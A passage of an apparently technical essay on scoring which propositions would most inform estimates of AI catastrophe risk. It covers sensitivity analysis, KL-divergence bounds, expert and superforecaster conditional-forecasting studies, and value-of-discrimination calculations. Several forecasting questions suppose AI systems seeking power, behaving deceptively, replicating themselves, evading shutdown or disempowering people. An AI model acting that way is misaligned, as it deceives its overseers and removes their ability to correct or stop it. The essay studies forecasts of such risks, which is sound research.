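| Rare trigger | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 0.49 | 0.0023 bits |
| Common factor | 50% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.016 | 0.0054 bits |

The trigger's gradient is thirty times larger than the common factor's, but the common factor carries more than twice as much information. The trigger is almost certainly false, and learning that it is false would hardly change anything.

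The effect of an input error depends on its likely size as well as the gradient. If the trigger's probability is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points, the risk changes by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.24 points if the common factor's probability is uncertain by 15 points. The trigger becomes the larger concern only if its probability could be off by about half a percentage point. The original estimate would then be several times too low, which is quite possible for a very rare event.

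*Understanding support for AI regulation* calculates Sobol indices for variables and also makes small changes to individual entries in its probability tables to find which entries most affect its predictions. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) apply Sobol indices to the table entries themselves. They turn each uncertain entry into an extra parent in the network, whose states are the entry's possible values. The method can then vary many entries at once and find interactions that one-at-a-time changes miss. In a small example with two medical tests, the probability of disease hardly responds when either test's chance of a positive result changes alone, but rises steeply when both increase.

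They tried the method on a network of 15 survey questions about the COVID-19 pandemic, with 55 uncertain entries. Each entry had a standard deviation of about 14 points, almost the same as that of Pilditch's roots. The entry with the second-highest gradient, 0.168, had a Sobol index of only about 0.0001. Across all entries, the rank correlation between the gradients and the first-order Sobol indices was 0.507.

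These figures, which would be a serious warning against gradients, are hard to accept. The target in this test is an ordinary probability, and the entries vary independently with equal spread. Each first-order index should therefore be proportional to the square of the gradient, for the same reason that average inputs are enough to calculate mutual information, and the two rankings should match exactly. The algorithm as printed rescales the varied entry in the same way as the other entries in its row, so the row no longer adds up to 100%, which may explain the mismatch. Treating uncertain entries as parents is sound and suits true-or-false networks well, but these results do not show how often gradients mislead.

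Total indices include interactions, so they can differ from gradients without either being wrong. When the probabilities of Pilditch's five roots vary, susceptibility has a total index of 78% and a first-order index of 66%. That gap is much narrower than the one for learning whether the roots are true or false, where the total index was 84% and the first-order index 19%. Interactions have less effect here because errors of 14 points are small compared with the jump from uncertain to true or false.

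### Two earlier models with uncertain inputs

Two projects from 2022 and 2023 applied second-order uncertainty to Carlsmith's argument. Their estimates are out of date, but both are relevant to how to summarise uncertain inputs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by a health economist writing as Froolow, was an entry in the same competition as Pilditch's essay. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises to ask about the risk once somebody has invented an AGI, and set no deadline.

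Multiplying the average answers for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then built thousands of artificial respondents by randomly picking one person's answer for each step. A single very low answer makes the whole product small, and no other answer can compensate because none can exceed 100%. More than half of the artificial respondents had a risk below 3%, and the essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

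That figure is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities. It reasonably describes a typical opinion, but the probability to use in a risk model is the ordinary average. If the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.6%. The ordinary average in Froolow's simulation was about 9.6%.

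Mixing different respondents' answers also removed any tendency for one person to be pessimistic throughout. When Froolow addressed this objection by multiplying each respondent's own answers, the ordinary average rose to about 17.3%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but the independence assumption could have nearly halved the estimated risk, and it would also distort a ranking by information.

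Froolow also looked for the steps that best distinguish low-risk from high-risk sets of answers, which is closer to learning a probability than to learning a fact. An early draft gives the difficulty of alignment as the best early differentiator. The posted version gives containment instead (whether people could stop an AGI from gaining enough power to disempower humanity), although its conclusion still names alignment.

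Using the survey averages as another stability test shows that the top-ranked proposition depends on the choice of respondents. When several steps are independent and all necessary, the least probable one ranks first. For all 42 respondents, that step is the AGI's power growing until it disempowers humanity, with a probability of 57% and a 25% share of the maximum information. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, its probability is 75.9% and it ranks third. The experts' least probable step, at 69.3%, is that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task.

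The second project is the interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, built in Analytica, a visual modelling program. It fits a curve to the spread of answers that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for each premise, and users can widen or narrow that spread. Starting from Carlsmith's own numbers, widening it lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. The article explains this with the identity

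E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is an average and cov is the covariance, which is zero for independent inputs. The probability of a catastrophe is the mean, so greater uncertainty about the premises does not make the world safer.

The wording of the argument can reverse the effect of a wider spread on the median. If a modeller lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, widening the spread lowers the median chance of survival, so catastrophe appears more likely. A ranking calculated from median inputs therefore depends on whether the premises describe survival or catastrophe. Using mean inputs avoids this problem.

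### Bounding errors with KL divergence

All of these tests require the modeller to describe the uncertainty in each input. *Model Uncertainty and Correctability for Directed Graphical Models* (Birmpa, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser assumption, that the correct network lies within some KL divergence of the published one, and calculates the largest error this could cause in the target. The correct network may differ from the published one in its arrows as well as its table entries.

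For a yes-or-no target, the worst case is easy to find. If the allowance is η bits and the published risk is p, the highest and lowest possible risks are the two values of q for which

D(q ‖ p) = η.

Birmpa and colleagues prove that some network reaches the limit. That network multiplies the probability of every history that ends in catastrophe by the same factor and rescales the rest. For Pilditch's 1.58% and an allowed divergence of only 0.01 bits, the risk could be anywhere from about 0.36% to 3.25%, a ninefold range.

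The method can also allow an error in only one part of the network, which yields a ranking. An allowance of 0.01 bits would let susceptibility rise from 20% to just under 25%, adding about 0.4 points to the risk. The same allowance adds about 0.16 points through opacity, 0.14 through viable design or feasible build, and 0.05 through blindness. For a root proposition and a small allowance, the change in risk is approximately

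√(2 ln 2 × η) × |g| × √(P(c) × P(not c)).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the square root of the proposition's variance reduction. Giving every root the same KL allowance therefore produces the same ranking as variance reduction, so it is not an independent check on that ranking.

The allowances are more informative when they differ. In a model of materials for fuel cells, Birmpa and colleagues estimated each component's allowance from its divergence from the available data. They then improved the most influential components with better data or a more detailed model. AI risk modellers have no such data for most propositions and would have to choose the allowances themselves.

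The bound also omits a case that matters for AI risk, a catastrophe without a viable design. The published network rules this out, and KL divergence is infinite when the correct network allows something that the published one rules out, so no finite allowance covers it. The method can test the probabilities that a modeller considered uncertain, but not those set to zero.

Worst-case rankings can also give too much weight to errors that are possible but implausible. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) compares worst-case sensitivity with a version that weights errors by their plausibility. In simulations with eight yes-or-no background variables, the two rankings were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The worst-case scores approached the maximum for every large group of variables, so they could not distinguish between those groups.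 The simulations tested estimates of cause and effect, not risk networks. In Pilditch's network, the two approaches rank the five roots in the same order, partly because all five have the same standard deviation. If evidence narrowed the range for susceptibility to two or three points either side of 20%, its likely error would move the risk by about 0.2 points, less than the 0.38 for opacity. Its worst-case score for a fixed allowance would stay the same.

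## Getting the numbers from forecasters

Pilditch and Carlsmith each chose the probabilities for their own models. A ranking that reflects more people's views requires asking them for probabilities, and few busy experts would fill in 73 table entries. But a forecaster can score a proposition by giving only three answers.

### Three answers per proposition

The forecaster gives P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). Because the probabilities after each answer must average out to P(U), the remaining number follows:

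P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)].

Only P(c) and P(U | c) are specific to each proposition, so scoring ten propositions takes 21 answers. However, these answers contain no information about how the propositions overlap.

P(U | not c) cannot be negative, so the answers must also satisfy

P(c) × P(U | c) ≤ P(U).

If a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and a warning sign a 20% chance, their probability of extinction given the warning sign cannot exceed 5%. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often break this rule at first, and their survey prompted people to revise such answers. They state the rule as a strict inequality, but a modeller should allow equality. Otherwise the check would reject every proposition that must be true for the catastrophe to happen.

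### The conditional trees study

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the probability of a target event. McCaslin and colleagues used this method in a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI risk that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Their target event was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers first interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term forecasts. Interviewees estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that would change their estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers offered $1,000 for an idea that led to one of the most valuable questions.

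A separate team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with precise conditions. One expert had imagined AI depriving many people of control over their lives in some administrative domain, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question, "administrative disempowerment", does not require an inadequate response and resolves "yes" if any of five things happens by 2030. One is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Another is that they freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year.

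Eight superforecasters then gave quick answers to the questions, spending about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers used these results to help choose 11 questions for a longer survey and added two popular ones from forecasting platforms. The same eight superforecasters had about 20 minutes per question, while 11 experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random. A later survey of seven of the superforecasters covered eight more platform questions and two interview questions dropped earlier. In total, 13 of the 75 interview questions received careful ratings.

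The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table shows each group's five highest-scoring questions, with the scores averaged across respondents.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters: share of maximum information | Experts: share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
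| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
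| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine matches graduate students in a broad test (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

These shares are much smaller than those in Pilditch's network, where the top proposition had 41%. Most of Pilditch's propositions are requirements for a catastrophe. The interview questions are easier to answer because they describe observable events, but the answers are less informative because extinction could still happen without most of those events.

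The difference between early and late questions was particularly large for the experts, whose average share was 0.63% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043) and did not depend on any single question or respondent. By the experts' own estimates, most of what they could learn by 2030 would do little to settle their uncertainty about extinction.

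### The comparison with platform questions

The study's main result is that interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative for superforecasters as popular platform questions with similar deadlines (p = 0.025). The rounded scores in the published table average 1.22% and 0.12%, a ratio of about ten. For later questions, the reported ratio was eleven, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

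The platform questions included whether a language model would beat a top chess player and whether an AI would generate a high-quality film. Both scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platform users often choose questions because the events interest them, not because the answers would predict extinction. A search for informative questions should therefore do better.

The researchers also selected the two sets differently. They chose the platform questions mainly for popularity, but chose several of the interview questions because they had scored well in the quick round, which included some of the same superforecasters. Two interview questions picked at random from the lower half of that round provide a rough check. One scored 0.26%, about the same as the best platform questions, and the other scored 0.02%, below most of them. The study is reasonable evidence that interviews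 followed by screening can produce better questions than selection by popularity, but much weaker evidence that a typical interview question is nine times better.

### How one person put a question at the top

Administrative disempowerment ranked first among the 2030 questions because of one superforecaster. This person gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the event a 0.5% chance, but thought that the event would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. The missing probability is

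P(U | not c) = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995 = 0.0503%.

The entropies are 0.01141 bits at 0.1%, 0.4690 bits at 10% and 0.00623 bits at 0.0503%. The score is therefore

I = 0.01141 − (0.005 × 0.4690 + 0.995 × 0.00623) = 0.0029 bits,

or 25% of the maximum. The share is high because half of this person's total risk lies in the 0.5% of cases where the event happens.

Small changes in these answers change the share a lot. If the event would raise the risk to 5% instead of 10%, the share falls to 10%. If the event has a 1% chance instead of 0.5%, the share rises to 59%, because the answers then imply that extinction can't happen without the event. Any chance above 1% would be inconsistent with the other two answers. Few people can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance for an event that has never happened.

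The other seven superforecasters gave the event an average probability of 18% and on average did not change their estimate of extinction. Their scores average about 0.5%, compared with 3.55% for the whole group. Using this lower average, the question would fall from first to fifth among the 2030 questions, and the advantage over platform questions would fall from about ten times to about six and a half times.

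McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer because, in such a small sample, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction in a larger population. They also checked that it did not look like a typing error. This is a fair reason to keep the answer, but the same person's earlier answers make it less convincing. Two months before, in the quick round, they had given administrative disempowerment a share of 1.8%, though the question was worded the same way. The person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, but the wording of that question did change. Even if the person does represent a faction, its views may not be stable.

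Averaging the scores also exaggerates such a person's influence. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to all eight superforecasters and averages their beliefs before calculating a score. If the other seven held their group's average views and made no update, administrative disempowerment would raise this reader's estimate of extinction only from 0.25% to 0.31%, and its share would be less than 0.1%. A group's average score measures how informative its members find a question individually, not how much the answer would tell someone who combines their views.

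To combine forecasters' views, a modeller needs to average each forecaster's P(c), P(U) and P(c) × P(U | c). Averaging their relative risks, P(U | c) / P(U), can produce impossible results. For administrative disempowerment, the superforecasters' average relative risk was 13.4 and their average P(c) was 16%. Multiplying these gives about 2.1, which would mean that the event accounts for more than twice the total risk.

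The choice between mean and median also affects the ranking. The quick round ranked questions by the superforecasters' median score, which largely ignores one extreme answer. This may be why the question about AI killing over a million people did not make the first cut. It was restored for the later survey and ranked first by mean score, again because of a single strong opinion.

### Testing the order

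No difference between two questions' average scores was statistically significant in either group. The smallest p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.638, so the order within the tables is only suggestive.

McCaslin and colleagues also tested the ranking by resampling, which simulates new groups of respondents from the existing answers, and counted how often each question ranked above the others. Among the superforecasters' 2030 questions, the one about administrative disempowerment ranked higher in 83% of its comparisons and the one about pathogens in 75%. Among the questions for later dates, the power-seeking question ranked higher in 87% of its comparisons and the question about a million deaths in 67%, although the power-seeking question's mean score was only a quarter as large.

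This check measures how much the result depends on particular respondents. If each simulated group is drawn in the usual way, with eight random picks with replacement, any given person is missing from about 34% of the groups. The extreme answer on administrative disempowerment therefore remains in about two thirds of the simulations, which helps explain that proposition's high success rate. Resampling cannot show how people outside the original eight would answer.

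Another check converts each person's scores to a common scale, so that someone whose scores are all high does not dominate. The pathogen question then comes first among the 2030 questions, even though nobody's answers gave it more than 5.2% of the maximum. This question may be the better choice for a modeller who wants one that many respondents find somewhat informative.

The same superforecasters took part in the quick round and the main survey, so comparing the two gives the most direct evidence about reliability. For 2030 questions, the correlation between their scores in the two rounds was 0.03. Deep learning revenue scored zero on every respondent's quick answers but ranked second in the main survey. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but this mostly reflects the extreme scores for the question about a million deaths. For the questions outside the top two, the correlations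 were between 0.1 and 0.4.

The colleagues who stood in for the experts did no better on the 2030 questions, where their rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' scores. A question about AI buying goods without human involvement came second among the experts' 2030 questions, though both groups had placed it in the lower half. Some of the 62 interview questions without careful ratings may therefore be better than those that made the final list. A quicker first round is still sensible, but one-minute conditional forecasts are too unreliable to filter the questions. Giving fewer questions more time would probably work better, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

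### What a conditional answer includes

Experts thought that administrative disempowerment would raise the risk of extinction by a factor of 1.9. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found this surprising, because such a warning could also lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that the experts might not expect this kind of event to prompt a useful response. In another of its studies, concerned participants expected the risk to fall after warnings that involved mass deaths or large-scale damage.

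The event is evidence that AI is dangerous, and it also changes what people do next. P(U | c) should include both effects. If they cancel out, the proposition scores zero even though it matters a great deal to the outcome. Interviewers can ask forecasters to estimate the effects separately, or add the government response as a separate proposition.

The way a question's conditions are written also affects forecasters' answers. The summary of one question about deceptive AI mentions a costly incident, but a leading AI company could meet the full conditions just by publicly reporting that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively. Such an easy condition raises P(c) but makes a "yes" less alarming. Forecasters who have the costly incident in mind will overestimate P(U | c), and the question will score too high.

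### Asking about combinations

To learn how the questions overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about every combination of four leading questions: administrative disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking. Each can be answered yes or no, which gives sixteen scenarios. Seven people estimated the probability of each scenario and the risk of extinction in it. The researchers made sure each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and showed them the overall risk their answers implied.

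The average risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. The pathogen and million-deaths events had a 2.8% chance of both happening, which would raise the risk from 0.94% to 6.2%.

These answers are enough to calculate the value of learning any of the four after any of the others, as the earlier sections did for Pilditch's network. The method requires 31 independent numbers, instead of the nine needed to score four questions separately. Each additional question roughly doubles the total, so it is practical only for a short list.

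The starting risk of 0.94% was also higher than the 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two of the seven people had raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five had not changed theirs. The researchers could not tell whether recent events or the exercise itself caused the increases.

### Treating inconsistent answers as information

Thinking about a proposition can change a person's estimate of the target before anyone learns whether the proposition is true. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes someone who first estimates the target at 10%, then estimates its probability with and without a related event, and gives answers that imply 13%. Hickman and Agrawal ask directly for P(U | not c), the probability of the target if the proposition is false. They do not require the person to reconcile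 the two figures, and they count the inconsistency as a sign that the proposition is informative.

Their score is the average KL divergence of the two conditional answers from the stated P(U). Let p be the stated probability, m the probability that the other answers imply, and q the target's probability after an answer. Each logarithm in the score splits into two parts:

log₂ (q / p) = log₂ (q / m) + log₂ (m / p).

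Averaging the first part, together with the matching terms for no catastrophe, gives the mutual information calculated from the implied probability. The values of q average out to m, so the rest gives the divergence between the implied and stated beliefs:

score = I(U; c) + D(m ‖ p).

The score therefore combines the expected value of learning the answer with the forecaster's change of mind from considering the question. If the forecaster moves from 10% to 13%, that change alone adds 0.0067 bits, or 1.4% of the target's entropy. A proposition with no bearing on the target would receive this score if the forecaster gave 13% for both conditional probabilities, and it would rank fifth among the 23 questions the superforecasters rated.

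The effect is often smaller than the mutual information. In the earlier example, where a forecaster stated a 5% risk but gave other answers that implied 6.8%, mutual information made up 0.098 of the 0.102 bits. The effect matters most when scores are low, as they usually are for questions about AI extinction.

Hickman and Agrawal are right that a change of mind is worth recording, since it shows that the first estimate left something out. But the forecaster has already gained that benefit without investigating the proposition, so a ranking of research topics should use only the mutual information and report the change of mind separately.

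The published code uses base-10 logarithms but labels the results as bits, so its scores are too small by a factor of 3.32, although their order is unaffected. It also stops with an error if either conditional probability is 0% or 100%. For example, if the target cannot occur unless the proposition is true, the target's probability given that the proposition is false is 0%.

Hickman and Agrawal also tested the method at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half of the people in one session wrote questions that might help predict a difficult target, such as the share of married couples worldwide who will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the questions by making forecasts. The judges also rated questions from a version of GPT-3.5 that the two had trained to write them, and did not know which questions came from the model. On average, the model's questions scored higher than the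 participants' questions. The test was very small, and because the score rewards inconsistency, some of the model's lead could have come from questions that led judges to revise their first estimate.

### Questions written by language models

Language models can now write clear forecasting questions in large numbers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that searched the web, proposed questions and checked each other's work. The agents produced 14,073 candidates from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, then kept 1,499. A human expert checked a random 100 and found three that had no valid answer, which suggests a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform where people write the questions. Automation could remove much of the labour that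 the conditional trees study required, but the filters selected for clarity and difficulty, not for how much an answer would reveal about a larger question.

The source material can also bias the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written from news articles about past events tend to concern things that happened. A test of question-writing based on such articles would probably make the questions look more informative than they were. Bosse and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about future events, and 71% of their questions resolved "no".

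*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write informative questions. The study used 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as probability estimates. For each question, eight language models proposed an event that should resolve within about a month and shift the price. The score, which requires no conditional forecasts, was the KL divergence between the average price in the 24 hours before the event resolved and the average in the 24 hours after.

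The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Random timing would have scored 0.007 bits, because prices move anyway, and picking the largest movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. For a target with a 24% chance, 0.016 bits is about 2% of the maximum, similar to the better interview questions. Scores correlated strongly with models' general ability (0.90), so newer models may well do better.

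Small differences in wording had large effects on a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. A question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43% when police announced two arrests. A question about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged scored 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when traders already expected them.

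Dai and colleagues report averages for each model because this method cannot score a single question. Mutual information averages over both possible answers, but only one occurs, so nobody observes what the price would have been after the other. Over many questions, the average KL divergence still estimates the average mutual information if prices are well calibrated and each price movement comes from the event in question. Other news on the same day can violate the second condition. The method also needs a market that will settle soon, so it cannot rank propositions about extinction by 2100, though it can test a model's skill at writing questions.

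A model asked to list the key uncertainties in advance may miss those that affect its own forecasts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast each of 59 basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus many times. They compared pairs of forecasts to find factual questions on which the reasoning differed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. The questions models named in advance matched these less often than a random shuffle of the same questions would. Analysing a single forecast helped but still missed many.

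This finding supports generating many forecasts before compiling a list of propositions. But Reber and colleagues define a crux by disagreement between forecasts, so the questions named in advance may still have been informative. If every forecast gives a proposition a 50% chance, the forecasts don't disagree, but learning the answer could still remove a great deal of uncertainty. A modeller could use repeated forecasts to find candidate propositions and then score each one with the usual three probabilities.

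### Public forecasts and the first deadlines

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to forecast extinction and four of the leading indicators on Metaculus. The series includes four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the risk of extinction if an indicator comes true and if it does not. More forecasters would reduce the influence of any one person, but in January 2025 the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had only 16. Their community estimate was 7.9%, compared with averages of 16% for superforecasters and 37% for experts in the 2023 survey.

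The study's earliest deadline is in 2026, for an interview question about AI systems helping to develop AI. Four more interview questions have deadlines in 2027. None of these five received a careful rating, so their outcomes cannot test the published ranking. The first deadline for a carefully rated question is 30 June 2027, for a platform question about whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The carefully rated interview questions have deadlines from 2030 onwards, though some could resolve "yes" sooner.

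McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their estimates of extinction risk change as they predicted. This would test the conditional forecasts, which have little evidence of accuracy so far. But it would test only one of the two conditional probabilities for each question, since each event will either have happened or not.

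## Finding the propositions behind a disagreement

A forecaster's score for a proposition measures how much that person expects to learn from finding out whether it is true. It doesn't measure whether the answer would bring two people who disagree closer together. An answer can be very informative to both of them and still push them further apart.

This happened in another Forecasting Research Institute project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 22 people for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and how it would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. One participant, given the pseudonym Vincent, thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and put the risk at 60% with the growth and 14% without it. Stella thought it would show that people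 could control powerful AI, and put the risk at 1% with the growth and 20% without it. By a new calculation from their answers, the question is worth 19% of the maximum information to Vincent and 18% to Stella. Their overall estimates, about 30% and 10%, are 20 percentage points apart, but would be 59 points apart if the growth happened.

People who interpret an answer in the same way may not converge either. If two people agree on the chance that a proposition is true, the expected gap between their estimates after learning the answer equals the present gap, because each person's two conditional estimates average out to their present one. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the proposition is.

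### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn an answer. The calculation that McCaslin and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Measure the present disagreement by adding the KL divergences in both directions. This is what each person would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right.
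2. Measure the disagreement again for each possible answer, using the two people's conditional forecasts.
3. Choose a compromise probability for the proposition by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is the square root of their product.
4. Average the two disagreements from step 2, weighted by the compromise probability, and subtract the result from the present disagreement.

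For a yes-or-no target, the sum in the first step simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log₂ [odds(a) / odds(b)],

where a and b are the two forecasts and odds(a) is a / (1 − a). If m is the compromise probability, then

VOD = D(now) − [m × D(if c is true) + (1 − m) × D(if c is false)].

Suppose Ann gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a proposition a 30% chance, and would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 30% if she learned the proposition was true. Ben's corresponding estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. From these numbers we can calculate how likely each of them would consider the catastrophe if the proposition were false.

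| Situation | Ann | Ben | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 0.880 bits |
| c is true | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.390 bits |
| c is false | 15.7% | 0.5% | 15.2 points | 0.781 bits |

Ann's odds for the proposition are 0.429 and Ben's are 0.053. The geometric mean is 0.150, which is a probability of 13%. The expected disagreement is therefore

0.131 × 0.390 + 0.869 × 0.781 = 0.729 bits,

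and the VOD is 0.880 − 0.729 = 0.150 bits, allowing for rounding. Learning the answer would remove about 17% of the disagreement. If the proposition is true, the gap in percentage points actually grows, but the disagreement in bits more than halves, because Ann's estimate falls from twenty times Ben's to three times.

These steps reproduce the shares that Rosenberg and colleagues report for three pairs of forecasters.

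A negative VOD means that two people should expect to disagree more after learning the answer. Vincent and Stella's VOD is −1.47 bits, and they should expect their disagreement to grow to nearly five times its present size. When two people give a proposition the same probability, VOD can't be positive, because the KL divergence between two averages is never larger than the average of the divergences.

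The result depends heavily on the compromise probability. The proposition would remove 25% of the disagreement if we use Ann's 30%, and 13% if we use Ben's 5%. Each of them expects the other's estimate to change on average, but not their own. If the right probability is 30%, Ben's estimate will on average rise from 1% to 3.4% and Ann's will stay at 20%. If it is 5%, Ann's estimate will on average fall to 16.4% and Ben's will stay at 1%.

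### A test with concerned and sceptical forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

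The target included extinction, as well as a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person summarised the other's views before the two looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

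The next table shows some of the leading questions. Each figure is a median, so the figures in a row can come from different people. The last column is the median over all 121 pairs of one concerned participant and one sceptic.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Share of maximum information: concerned | Share of maximum information: sceptics | Share of disagreement removed |
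|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
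| World economy grows more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers was the most informative of those due by 2030, but its answer was expected to widen the disagreement more than any other. Most sceptics would not change their estimates whatever the answer. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, and its VOD was negative, as the argument about equal probabilities would suggest.

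The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find those three abilities. Either its ten-minute or its one-hour version was the best 2030 question for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was best for more than seven.

The median pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned and put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%, while Blake's would stay close to 0.2% either way. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the 5.35% reduction in KL disagreement to the 22.7-point gap and conclude that the question would close 1.2 points of it. Averaging the gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

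Even this small convergence depends on using a compromise probability of 22% for the finding, between Yael's 31.5% and Blake's 15%. The average gap would stay at 22.7 points with Yael's probability and fall to 20.9 with Blake's. Blake expects Yael to become less worried, while Yael expects no change on average, so the published figure doesn't mean that both expect to agree more by 2030.

The same issue affects the most divisive question. Its median pair was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at one in a billion and would not change her estimate. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates and Claire gave 1%, for a compromise of 4.8%. At 4.8%, the researchers probably won't change their minds, and that outcome would raise Riley's estimate to 33.8%. Using Riley's own 20% instead shrinks the VOD from −10.33% to about −0.3%. Because the compromise can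 produce most of the result, a modeller who reports VOD should also report it at each person's own probability.

The participants' beliefs about catastrophe changed little during the project. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. The debate itself therefore probably accounts for only part of the small narrowing between the medians.

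### Why the two groups still disagreed

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the collaboration pointed out one important omission. The concerned group's first argument was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics left this out of their version of that group's list. The sceptics' own case was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group thought that the outcome it considered unlikely would require many things to happen.

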